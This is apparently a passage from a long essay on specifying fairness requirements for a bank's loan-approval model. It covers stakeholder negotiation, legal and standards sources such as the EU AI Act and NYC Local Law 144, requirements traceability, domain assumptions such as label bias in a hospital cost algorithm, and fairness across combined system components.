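Suppose 500 men and 500 women with the same kind of job apply for loans. A model that doesn't use sex approves 400 of the men (80%) and 350 of the women (70%).

A developer who follows Team 1 starts with conditional statistical parity and lowers the threshold for women until the bank approves 400 of them. Suppose 40 of the refused men have scores above the new threshold for women. In the simple form of counterfactual fairness that the participants discussed, a tester changes only the protected feature. Each of these 40 men would have got a loan as a woman, so each has a valid complaint. If the bank approves all 40, the approval rate for men rises to 88%, which creates a new gap of eight points. The developer then has to lower the threshold for women again, which may lead to more complaints.

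A developer who follows Team 3 starts with counterfactual fairness and keeps the same threshold for everyone. The ten-point gap in conditional statistical parity remains, and the developer can only report it unless the bank finds better information about the applicants. Whether 50 women get loans therefore depends on the order of the metrics.

A limit on the acceptable gap could remove the conflict. The original model passes both tests if the team accepts a gap of ten points, but fails one if the team accepts only five. Luo and colleagues do not report that any team agreed on a limit. In Team 2, members' own limits for combinations of features ranged from 0 to 30 points. Someone would also have to choose which of the four legitimate factors to use.

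The teams settled part of the dispute. Each excluded at least five of the eight metrics and ranked the rest, which is more guidance than most developers get. But they left the hardest decisions, the limit and the factors, to the developer, who could reasonably choose ones that the model already satisfies. In WinWin terms, each team agreed on an option without checking whether it raised a new issue. A moderator could have shown the teams what happens to the 50 women and 40 men under each ranking, and asked them to continue.

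The participants also all represented the same kind of stakeholder. Nobody spoke for the lender, and nobody stood to gain or lose money. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the procedure with other stakeholders, such as policymakers.

### Simulated bargaining

Developers usually choose the limits that the teams left open. *Bargaining Over Bias* (2026) proposes that stakeholders negotiate these limits as a contract with three terms: the largest disparity they will accept, a weight for harm, and an "accuracy budget". The paper compares ways of negotiating this contract in a computer simulation with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds.

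Nash bargaining, in its standard form, selects the deal with the largest product of everyone's gains over what they would have without a deal. The paper's proposed method first narrows the choice using medians and then applies Nash bargaining. It scored 4.06 on social welfare, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone, and produced an agreement in every round, while a rule requiring unanimity never produced one.

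"Social welfare" here is the sum of the satisfaction of the stakeholders who take part in the negotiation. As the paper notes, this is different from what happens to demographic groups afterwards. Suppose 11 of the 20 participants work in the lending industry and would accept a gap of ten points, while the other nine are applicants who want at most two. The median is ten points, which would satisfy most participants, but the result would also affect thousands of applicants who did not take part. The simulation is useful for comparing procedures once the right people are included, but it provides no evidence that the resulting model is fairer.

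### The objection from power

For *Negotiating AI fairness*, Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) interviewed 29 experts, collected 171 complete survey responses through organisations that work with groups at risk of discrimination, and held six workshops. One expert had worked with lenders, who wanted AI to be systematic, and with potential borrowers, who wanted it to be compassionate and consider their personal history. Gibin and colleagues believe people should negotiate such differences, but warn that negotiation tends to favour those with more power, and that vulnerable people often have little say or are left out.

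This could happen with the loan model. The lender owns the data, invites the participants and employs the people who write the options. If the talks fail, it keeps its present model and the applicants' group gets nothing, so it can reject any change that costs it more than a little. The result may be close to what the lender would have done anyway, but it can now say that the applicants agreed. Theory W doesn't prevent this, because a lending project can make money without the applicants it refuses, and they may therefore not count as "success-critical".

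Gibin and colleagues did not observe lenders and applicants negotiating, so their warning depends on what experts told them and on earlier research. The other studies give it some indirect support. Participation was uneven in the WinWin projects, and a few people dominated Team 3 in the EARN study even though none of them had authority over the others. Luo and colleagues suggest a scoring rule that gives three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Under this rule, the five members' own rankings give conditional statistical parity ten points and counterfactual fairness six, but the team put counterfactual fairness first. Its supporters may have had better arguments, but it is hard to tell from the outcome alone whether they persuaded the others or dominated them.

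Experts can also influence the outcome by choosing the options. In Gibin and colleagues' method, computer scientists first selected the suitable measures and split them into parts, and social scientists helped turn these into plain-language options for others to rank. For financial decisions, respondents preferred equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) to equal approval rates, equal true negative rates or equal accuracy. Conditional statistical parity, the favourite in the EARN study, was not one of the four options.

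A further objection is that some claims should not be open to bargaining, however equal the parties are. Suppose the applicants' group stops objecting to ethnic discrimination in return for lower fees. A woman whom the bank refuses next year because of her ethnicity never agreed to that trade, and the group was not entitled to waive her right not to be discriminated against.

This objection is convincing for a case like hers, but less helpful for choosing between metrics. The regulator and the applicants' group may both believe in a right against discrimination but disagree about whether equal opportunity or equal approval rates would respect it. Declaring one of these criteria non-negotiable would decide the dispute without negotiation.

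### Constraints, voting rules and recorded dissent

One reply to the objection from power is to fix some constraints before the negotiation starts, including any that the law imposes. The parties could then bargain over how large a gap to accept, for example, but not over whether the bank has to measure it. Constraints can also change what happens if the talks fail. If the regulator will not allow the model without an agreement, the bank can no longer leave the talks and use the model anyway.

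However, fixed constraints don't always help the weaker side. In the loan example, fixing the regulator's five-point limit in advance would have ruled out raising the threshold for group A, one of the two options that gave the applicants' group what it wanted. The people who choose the constraints therefore need to justify them to everyone affected.

Voting rules can limit the influence of confident speakers. Luo and colleagues had the Borda method ready in case a team got stuck. It gives each choice more points the higher voters rank it. Across all 18 participants, their similar 3-2-1 rule would have put conditional statistical parity first with 36 points, ahead of consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. They are wary of relying on such rules because doing so treats a social problem as a technical one.

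Every decision rule also favours someone. Majority voting favours whoever has the most seats, and unanimity protects a minority but also lets the lender block any change. An online vote would bring in more applicants, but Yokota and Nakao warn that stakeholder feedback can be uneven or manipulated. EasyWinWin lets people submit win conditions anonymously, so that junior staff can contradict their managers without risking their jobs. Anonymity would help a loan officer who thinks the model is unfair, but not an applicants' group that the lender can ignore.

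The remaining reply is to record dissent. Easterbrook criticises conventional systems analysis methods for avoiding conflict, because nobody can later trace how it was resolved. A WinWin record includes rejected options, open issues and who raised them. For the loan model, the record could show that the applicants' group wanted a gap of at most five points in approval rates, that the agreed model left a gap of 16, and that the group accepted this only because the bank promised to review short credit records.

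Such a record can make an agreement harder to undo quietly. Boehm and Kitapci describe a project team that decided not to reuse an existing software module because the maintainer warned that it would be risky and expensive to maintain. When the project fell behind schedule, a new manager proposed reusing the module, and the record allowed the developers to check whether the warning still applied. A new manager at the bank might want to save money by ending the reviews of short credit records. The record would show that this breaks the agreement with the applicants' group. Curto and Comim (2023), in *SAF*, propose treating fairness as an ongoing agreement with stakeholders, partly to challenge unequal power. Under their proposal, the bank would have to negotiate again before ending the reviews.

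## Law and standards as sources of fairness requirements

A bank that wants to settle some constraints before it negotiates will look first at the law. Ramadan and colleagues criticise their vague loan requirement partly because it ignores legal duties such as those in the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They add that knowledge of such duties is often implicit and scattered across many documents. Requirements engineers have a method for extracting duties from legal texts, but it can extract only as much of a fairness criterion as lawmakers wrote into them.

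### From legal text to requirements

Breaux, Vail and Antón (2006), in *Towards Regulatory Compliance*, described the usual way of deriving requirements from regulations as ad hoc and error-prone, because legal texts are full of ambiguities. Breaux and Antón (2008), in *Analyzing Regulatory Rules for Privacy and Security Requirements*, offer a more systematic way. An engineer works through the whole text:

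1. Classify each statement as a definition, a right, an obligation or a constraint. A right is something a person or organisation may do, and an obligation is something they must do. An express prohibition also counts as an obligation.
2. Use the definitions to work out whom each rule covers.
3. Rewrite each rule with one subject, one action and one object. List the constraints that limit it, with the paragraph each one came from.
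4. Go through the text again to follow the cross-references, and copy in the constraints they lead to.
5. Where the text makes an exception, record which rule takes priority.

Breaux and Antón analyzed the Privacy Rule, an American regulation on medical information. Two people working together spent about 55 hours on its 55 pages and extracted 300 rules with 1,894 constraints. One provision uses an ambiguous "and" to join eight kinds of information that a hospital may disclose. The software has to handle one case if "and" means all eight together, but 255 if it means any selection of one or more.

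Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers the data behind "high-risk" AI systems, and a new Article 4a supplements it. An engineer at a bank might extract these rules from them:

| Type | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The provider must examine its data sets for possible biases | Article 10(2)(f) |
| Constraint | These are biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits | Article 10(2)(f) |
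| Obligation | The provider must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them | Article 10(2)(g) |
| Right | The provider may exceptionally process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary for the purpose | Article 4a(1) |

Article 10 doesn't identify who has to do these things, but Article 16 makes providers responsible for meeting the requirements in this part of the Act, and a bank that builds its own model is a provider. No cross-reference, however, links "biases" to a metric or "appropriate" to a number. Breaux and Antón remark that lawmakers often write ambiguously on purpose, to allow broad interpretation. An auditor could use the extracted rules to verify that the bank examined its data, but not to test whether the model is fair.

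### The four-fifths guideline

The American four-fifths guideline comes closer to a complete criterion. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths that of the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally treat the gap as "evidence of adverse impact" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*).

Federal agencies wrote the guideline in 1978 for hiring and promotion, so it does not bind a lender, but the same calculation can be applied to loans. The loan model approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, a ratio of 0.75, which is below 0.8. To reach 0.8, the bank would have to approve 640 people in group B, 40 more than now. The review of short credit records in the negotiation example adds exactly those 40 approvals. If loan officers instead overturn one refusal in ten in both groups, group B gets the same 40 extra loans, but group A's approval rate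 rises to 82%, so the ratio is 0.78, still below 0.8.

The guideline is a looser version of demographic parity, so the loan model fails it despite satisfying equal opportunity. Some researchers apply demographic parity more strictly. In the German credit data, Verma and Rubin counted approval rates of 81% for men and 75% for women as a failure of demographic parity, but the ratio of those rates is 0.93, which meets the guideline.

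A low ratio does not settle a legal case. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of the enforcing agencies, calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", and an employer can defend a selection test by showing that the job requires it. A lender would similarly argue that its model predicts repayment. Someone still has to judge whether the justification is adequate, even if engineers automate the calculation of the ratio.

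### New York City's published ratios

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audit must include the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, answers questions about how the bias audit works. Auditors calculate the impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, though they may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. They use records of the tool's past decisions, or test data if there are too few records. They may not guess a candidate's sex or ethnicity from other information.

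Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 every year and still comply. The agency confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law also sets no standard for test data or statistical significance.

A good ratio can also mislead. If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. Missing data can also make the ratio misleading. Suppose a selection tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. It also advances 10 of 40 people who did not state their sex. If those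 40 were all women, the true ratio would be 0.74.

Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. When they allowed for missing data, they found that many tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software.

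Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, is named for this situation. It finds that the audits are hard to find and use, which limits their value to ordinary job seekers. Of the 386 impact ratios it collected, 96% were above 0.8. That share may overstate how fair the tools are in general, because employers with poor results have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them.

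Enforcement has been weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an investigation by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, which found enforcement "ineffective". The city agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

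### The AI Act and its missing standards

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use, so the loan model would have to comply with Article 10. The current text of *Article 10* requires data that are "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the bank will use the system, but it contains no fairness metric, threshold or list of groups.

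These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Models in service before the deadline stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that retrains its model every quarter will therefore need to know whether retraining counts as such a change.

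The delay arose partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

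The standard on bias is a draft, prEN 18283, dated November 2026 in the German standards body's catalogue entry, *Artificial Intelligence* (DIN, 2026). It defines measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, so it may supply some of what Article 10 leaves out. But its scope includes bias that is unwanted by the provider and the deployer "according to their specification of the AI system". An engineer who consults the standard to learn what to specify may therefore find that it refers to the bank's own specification.

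The international document ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers the treatment of unwanted bias in machine learning. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, points out that the document is a technical specification, not a full standard.

### Process, documentation and vocabulary

Some standards deliberately leave the choice of fairness metric open. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, prescribes a process in which a project team finds out what its stakeholders value, ranks those values, and turns them into requirements that it can trace through the design. If the stakeholders value fairness, the team has to write requirements for it, but the team can choose the metric, such as equal opportunity or demographic parity.

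IEEE 7003-2024, a standard on algorithmic bias, calls for developers to keep a "bias profile" of the system, in which they record who could be affected, how well the data represent those people, and how they assessed the bias. The profile would be a natural place to record the loan requirement's rationale and known limitations.

ISO/IEC 25059, the 2023 quality model for AI systems, mainly supplies vocabulary. It adds qualities such as robustness and transparency to the general software quality standard, which has no entry for fairness. It includes fairness under "societal and ethical risk mitigation" rather than as a separate entry, and sets no numerical criterion for it.

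| Instrument | Metric | Threshold | Groups | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths guideline | Ratio of selection rates | 0.8, as a rule of thumb | Race, sex, ethnic group | The employer's selection figures |
| Local Law 144 | The same ratio, or a ratio of shares above the median score | None | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations | Yearly independent audit |
| AI Act, Article 10 | None | None | No list, but refers to EU discrimination law | Examination of the data sets |
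| IEEE 7000 | Team's choice | Team's choice | Team's choice | Record of values and requirements |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Bias profile |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | None | None | None | None |

The two instruments that specify a metric both compare selection rates, and neither uses equal opportunity or predictive parity. A bank that requires equal opportunity, meaning equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants, has therefore chosen that metric itself, even if its specification cites the law as the reason.

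### How American policy on disparate impact changed

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule that harms one group more than others can create liability even without intent to discriminate. This gave American lenders a legal reason to compare approval rates across groups. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order told agencies to give such enforcement low priority and to review their pending cases, including those about credit.

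Several agencies acted on the order in 2025. In July the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would not allow disparate-impact claims. In December the Justice Department repealed its regulations on disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money.

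An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and workers can still sue under it. States also have their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest after alleging that its AI model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

Suppose the two groups in the loan example differ in ethnicity. In early 2025 a federal bank examiner could have treated the ratio of 0.75 as a warning sign. By the end of the year a federal examiner would have ignored the same ratio for the same model and applicants, while a state official might still have opened an investigation. If the bank had lowered the threshold for group B to raise the ratio, refused applicants from group A could have complained of disparate treatment, which remains illegal.

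### Volatile requirements and traceability

Requirements volatility is how much requirements change while people are building or using a system. Security requirements are volatile too, but they often change because someone has discovered a new kind of attack, and few stakeholders would dispute that the bank has to respond. The order of April 2025 contained no new evidence about applicants, so a stakeholder who thought the old criterion was fair has no reason to think differently.

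Engineers manage changing requirements through traceability, keeping links from each requirement back to its sources and forward to its tests. Breaux and Antón call a system compliant if it does nothing that a regulation forbids, and accountable if someone can also show which rules apply to each thing it does. Traceability links help engineers tell whether a compliant system is also accountable. A loan model could be compliant by luck, without anyone at the bank knowing which changes in the law might affect it.

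Suppose the bank's specification requires a ratio of at least 0.8 and links this requirement to three sources: federal supervision, a state law, and a promise to the applicants' group. When an executive order changes the federal policy, an engineer follows the links, finds that the other two sources still apply, and keeps the requirement. If the specification contained only the number, a manager who had read about the order might delete it.

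Until July 2026, Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed sensitive data to be processed for bias testing. An amending regulation then deleted that paragraph and put a wider permission in Article 4a, which also covers companies that only use a high-risk system. A bank that had recorded its sources by paragraph could search for "10(5)" and find every document it needed to update.

The link between the legal text and the metric is the weakest. If the bank traces its five-point limit on the equal opportunity gap to Article 10(2)(f), that link depends on an interpretation by someone at the bank. Breaux and Antón hold that engineers must justify such interpretations, so the bank should store its lawyers' reasoning with the link, much as a softgoal graph stores claims. Otherwise a later reader will assume that the five-point limit came from the law.

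### Whether law should settle the criterion

The best argument for letting the law set the fairness criterion is that it protects people who are absent when the requirements are negotiated. In the negotiation example, the lender owned the data and could walk away from any proposal that cost it money. A legislature answers to voters, who include refused applicants, and its rules bind the lender's competitors too. An applicant can also enforce a legal right in court, but usually not a promise in a specification. If fairness is contested, people may accept a decision from an elected body more readily than one from a bank's developers.

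Supporters of this view have to address the gaps in the table, because when lawmakers leave the metric open, someone with less authority chooses it. In Europe that may be a standards committee, and *Standardised bias?* identifies limits to what such committees can do, in practice and on grounds of legitimacy and fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have also decided, as a temporary step, to skip the final vote on AI standards if the public consultation goes well, and to deal with any comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for the bias standard, banks may apply a measure that an organisation objected to during the consultation before anyone answers the objection.

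Another objection is that legal criteria change with governments. Opponents of disparate-impact liability would reply that democracy should work this way, and that such liability was itself unfair because it pressured companies to consider race. Either side can make the argument about democracy when it wins an election, so stakeholders who care about a criterion have reason to also write it into their own agreement.

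The law is most useful to an engineer where it is specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, forbids discrimination by race, sex, marital status and several other characteristics, so no stakeholder can bargain those protections away. A duty to measure or publish also helps, because it gives applicants figures to argue about. The bank will usually have to choose the metric and the threshold itself, within these limits. It should label those choices as its own, so that stakeholders know they can ask the bank to change them.

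## What must be assumed about the world and the data

After the bank chooses a metric and a threshold, it needs a system that meets them. A system can satisfy its specification and still not give applicants the fairness the bank required. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained how this can happen in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), which separates what people want, what the machine does and what is true of the world regardless of the machine.

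### A turnstile and a handbrake

Zave and Jackson's scheme has three parts:

- R, the requirements, describes the world as stakeholders want it to be.
- K, the domain knowledge, describes the world as it is, whatever the machine does.
- S, the specification, describes what the machine shall do.

Engineers have to show that R follows from K and S together, which Zave and Jackson write as K, S ⊢ R. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) quotes this as one of five conditions for finished requirements work. The others are that the customer accepts R as complete, that K is true, that the machine can do S by itself, and that K and S do not contradict each other. If they did, S would appear to satisfy every requirement, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

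Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The computer that controls the turnstile can't apply this rule directly, because it gets no signal when a visitor enters. It can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. An engineer could argue as follows:

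1. Nobody enters without first pushing the barrier, and each push admits one visitor (K). Entries therefore never exceed pushes.
2. Nobody can push a locked barrier (K).
3. The computer shall keep the barrier locked unless coins outnumber pushes (S). Pushes therefore never exceed coins.
4. Entries therefore never exceed payments (R).

If a child climbs over the barrier, R fails even though the computer satisfied S. Testing the computer would not reveal the problem, because the false statement is in K.

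In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car whose handbrake should release when the driver wants to set off. The controller can't detect what the driver wants, so it uses engine speed as a proxy and releases the brake when the engine speeds up. This works as long as the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioner also speeds up the engine, and the handbrake releases by mistake.

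### What the loan model takes for granted

The bank requires that approval rates among applicants who would repay differ by at most five percentage points between groups A and B. Jackson and Zave allow a specification to mention only things the machine can detect, to constrain only things it controls, and to depend only on the past and present. The bank's requirement would not count as a specification under these rules, because the model can't detect whether an applicant would repay, and repayment is in the future.

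S therefore has to use a substitute, for example: "Among past applicants whom the records class as having repaid, the model shall approve members of both groups at rates that differ by at most five points." To get from there to R, the bank needs several assumptions:

| Assumption in K | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| Recorded repayment reflects ability to repay equally well in both groups | The records class people who pay late but in full as defaulters, and more of them are in group B |
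| Future applicants resemble past ones | The bank starts advertising to seasonal workers |
| Refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with similar records | Loan officers approved people with short records only if they knew them personally |
| Loan officers follow the model equally often in both groups | Officers overturn refusals mainly for group A |

The first assumption concerns whether a metric is valid, which Jacobs and Wallach's tests address. The second can fail even when the records contain no errors. Suppose the model approves 95% of creditworthy applicants with a regular salary and 70% of those with irregular income. If 80% of the creditworthy applicants in each group have a regular salary, the model approves 90% of creditworthy applicants in each. If only half of those in group B have a regular salary the next year, the model approves 82.5% of them, which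 leaves a gap of 7.5 points between the groups although nobody has changed the model.

Van Lamsweerde points out that people can negotiate or weaken a requirement but not a fact. This makes the scheme useful in a dispute about fairness. The lender and the applicants' group can bargain over whether the limit should be five points or three, but they need evidence to determine whether the bank's records are equally accurate for both groups. Someone who objects to the model because of past exclusion from credit may accept every assumption in the table and still reject R.

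### When cost stood in for medical need

The American hospital software that Ramadan and colleagues cite is a real case in which K was false. The extra-care programmes had limited places, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes, so the software had to pick out the patients who would benefit most. In Zave and Jackson's terms:

- R: The patients with the greatest medical need get the extra care.
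- S: The software predicts each patient's future health care costs and selects those with the highest predictions.
- K: Patients who are equally ill cost equally much.

The software met its specification because it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. But K was false. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports. Correcting the disparity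 would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs in each group would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and his co-authors discovered the problem by comparing the scores with signs of illness, which the specification did not mention. A bank that wants to check K also needs evidence from outside its specification, such as how many of the people it recorded as defaulters later paid in full.

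The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings may not apply elsewhere. However, the manufacturer confirmed the bias using national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried changing S so that it depended less on the false assumption. Their new target combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, and it reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

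### Why removing the protected attribute is not enough

A specification that the model's inputs exclude the applicant's group is easy to write and check. But if R is that group membership shall make no difference to the decision, the bank also has to assume that the remaining inputs carry no information about the group.

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 applicants in group A live in the north of a city, and 800 of the 1,000 in group B live in the south. A model that approved everyone in the north and no one in the south would approve 80% of group A and 20% of group B without using group membership. Ramadan and colleagues describe a similar case from 2016, in which Amazon's software excluded some neighbourhoods with African American communities from a free-delivery service, although it did not use customers' ethnicity.

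The bank can test this assumption by training a second program to guess each applicant's group from the other inputs. The program could guess correctly 80% of the time from the postcode alone, so the assumption is false. Deleting every input that reveals something about the group might make the assumption true, but would probably leave the bank with little to predict repayment from.

Even that would not help if the problem were in the outcome the model learns to predict. In the hospital case, unequal access to care had lowered Black patients' recorded costs. A model that predicted those costs accurately would still underestimate these patients' needs, whichever inputs it used.

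### What is different about a learned component

Turnstile software also depends on assumptions about the world, but an engineer writes its rule by hand. In machine learning, an algorithm searches a large set of candidate programs for one that scores well on a chosen metric, as Giray (2020) describes in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*. Finding a program this way makes it harder to show that R follows from K and S.

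A learned model has no written rule to inspect. A bank's old lending rule might have refused anyone who missed a payment in the past two years, and an applicants' group could read that rule and argue that two years is too long. A learned model may instead treat missed payments differently depending on dozens of other inputs. Some models are simple enough to read, such as a logistic regression with one weight for each input, but even then a weight records a pattern in the data and not a reason that anyone gave.

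The training data are also, in effect, part of the specification. If the bank adds records from a period when it seldom lent to group B, the model may start refusing more people in that group, even though nobody has changed a requirement. The choice of records and of the outcome to predict therefore deserves the same review as a written requirement.

Finally, engineers know only how well a learned model works over a population. With the old rule, they could prove that nobody with a recent missed payment would get a loan. For the learned model, they can estimate that it approves about 90% of creditworthy applicants in group B, but they can't tell from this which people it will wrongly refuse. Two models could each approve 540 of the 600 creditworthy applicants in group B and refuse a different 60. Van Lamsweerde notes that requirements of the form "in at least X% of the cases" make the argument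 from K and S to R much more complicated, and that engineers have little support for handling such requirements.

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, conclude that learned systems cannot realistically be specified completely in advance. They use failures to find what K and R omitted. In their example, a car has to brake for pedestrians. A program generates scenarios from a list of possible people, weather conditions and movements, and a simulator runs them. Failures occurred with small children, with people crossing from left to right and in bad weather. The engineers then group similar failures and decide whether to change the system, the requirement or the stated assumptions.

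A bank could generate artificial applications in the same way. If it found that the model often refuses reliable seasonal workers in group B, it could retrain the model on more records of such workers, which changes S, or declare that the model is only for people with a regular salary, which changes K. It is reasonable to declare that a car is not for use in extreme fog, but a bank that excludes seasonal workers from its model has to offer them another way to get a loan. Otherwise it has only moved the unfairness from the model to the rule that excludes them. The method also finds failures only in the kinds of scenario that someone thought to include, as Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge.

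### Machine learning as requirements engineering

Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that machine learning is itself a form of requirements engineering. People use machine learning mainly when they can't write down the rule they want, such as how to recognise a good borrower. The model then has no specification to violate, so a wrong prediction is not a bug in the usual sense, and the training algorithm may have worked perfectly. The model is more like a specification derived from examples, and the question is whether it is the right one. El-Soufi and Fleischmann likewise argue in their course slides, *SE4AI Requirements and Risks* (2020), that programmers can implement a model faithfully and still get bad results because the model itself is the mistake.

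On this view, checking a learned model is mostly validation. That fits the hospital software, whose developers could have tested its cost predictions for years without learning that cost was the wrong thing to predict. The view also implies that collecting training data resembles elicitation, so the bank should ask whose experience the data represent and who is missing.

The comparison is also weaker because stakeholders in elicitation say what they want, whereas training data mostly record what happened. Jackson and Zave insist on keeping these two kinds of statement apart. If the bank trains its model on loan officers' past decisions, the officers' refusals of people with short credit records become a requirement to refuse such people, although no stakeholder asked for it. If that requirement were written in a specification, people could at least object to it. Kästner's argument therefore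 supports validating models thoroughly more than it supports treating the data as the stakeholders' wishes.

If training a model involves setting requirements, data scientists are doing requirements work, even if they don't call it that. In 2019, Andreas Vogelsang and Markus Borg interviewed four data scientists. According to the summary by Pei, Liu and colleagues (2022) in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg identified several changes to requirements engineering, including the need to elicit performance measures for models and new quality requirements such as explainability and freedom from discrimination. With only four interviews, their study can suggest what to research but can't show how common a practice is.

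Later reviews suggest that the work is poorly divided. Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024) reviewed 126 studies in *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?* They warn that when data scientists specify the high-level requirements, the resulting systems may put data quality ahead of stakeholders' needs. They also found that the gap between machine learning engineers and end users was among the most common challenges. Pei and colleagues list the concerns that the literature most often associates with each role, with fairness under business experts and model performance under data scientists. If a bank divides the work this way, the person who chooses the outcome to predict may never discuss that choice with the person responsible for fairness.

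### Data, model or whole system

Engineers must also decide which part of the system a fairness requirement applies to. *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2022) distinguishes the training data, the learning algorithm, the trained model, its results and the wider system that acts on those results. It defines fairness as the ability of a system "to operate in a fair and unbiased manner", which is circular and does not help an engineer choose among these parts.

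The same researchers had already interviewed practitioners about such qualities, and they later followed up with a larger survey of people in industry and academia. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2023), in *Non-functional requirements for machine learning*, report that most practitioners define qualities over the whole system, several also define them over the model, and few have considered them for data. The interviewees preferred to measure qualities on the model, while the survey participants preferred to measure them on the whole system. These answers concern quality requirements in general. Participants disagreed about how important fairness is, and academics rated it higher than people in industry did.

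If a bank defines fairness over the whole system but measures only the model, it needs an assumption to connect them. The assumptions differ at each level:

| Level | Possible requirement | What the bank still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training records include at least 5,000 repaid loans from each group | Training on these records produces a model with similar approval rates for creditworthy people |
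| Model | The model's approval rates for creditworthy applicants differ by at most five points | Loan officers follow the model equally often in both groups |
| Whole system | The bank's final approval rates for creditworthy applicants differ by at most five points | The records correctly show who would repay |

The whole-system requirement is closest to what applicants care about, but a data scientist can't meet it alone because it also depends on the loan officers. The bank could write requirements at all three levels and record the assumptions that connect them. If the final approval rates differ by eight points and the model's differ by only two, the bank knows to look at what the officers do. Requirements for the data are useful because the bank can check them before it trains a model, and they are the ones the practitioners most often overlooked.

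### Fair parts in an unfair system

In the bank that Ramadan and colleagues describe, the program that sets credit limits receives a money-laundering score based partly on nationality. The law allows banks to use nationality for the score because they must check who their customers are. Suppose the developers of the credit program have removed nationality from their data and assume that nothing else reveals it. That assumption may be true until the program starts receiving the score. Each program could pass a separate review, but a customer's nationality would still influence how much she can borrow.

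Connecting parts can cause unfairness even when the programs share no data. Suppose the bank gives a loan only to applicants who pass both the money-laundering check and the credit model. Among creditworthy applicants, the results might be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the money-laundering check | 720 of 800, 90% | 540 of 600, 90% |
| Pass the credit model | 720 of 800, 90% | 540 of 600, 90% |
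| Pass both | 720 of 800, 90% | 480 of 600, 80% |

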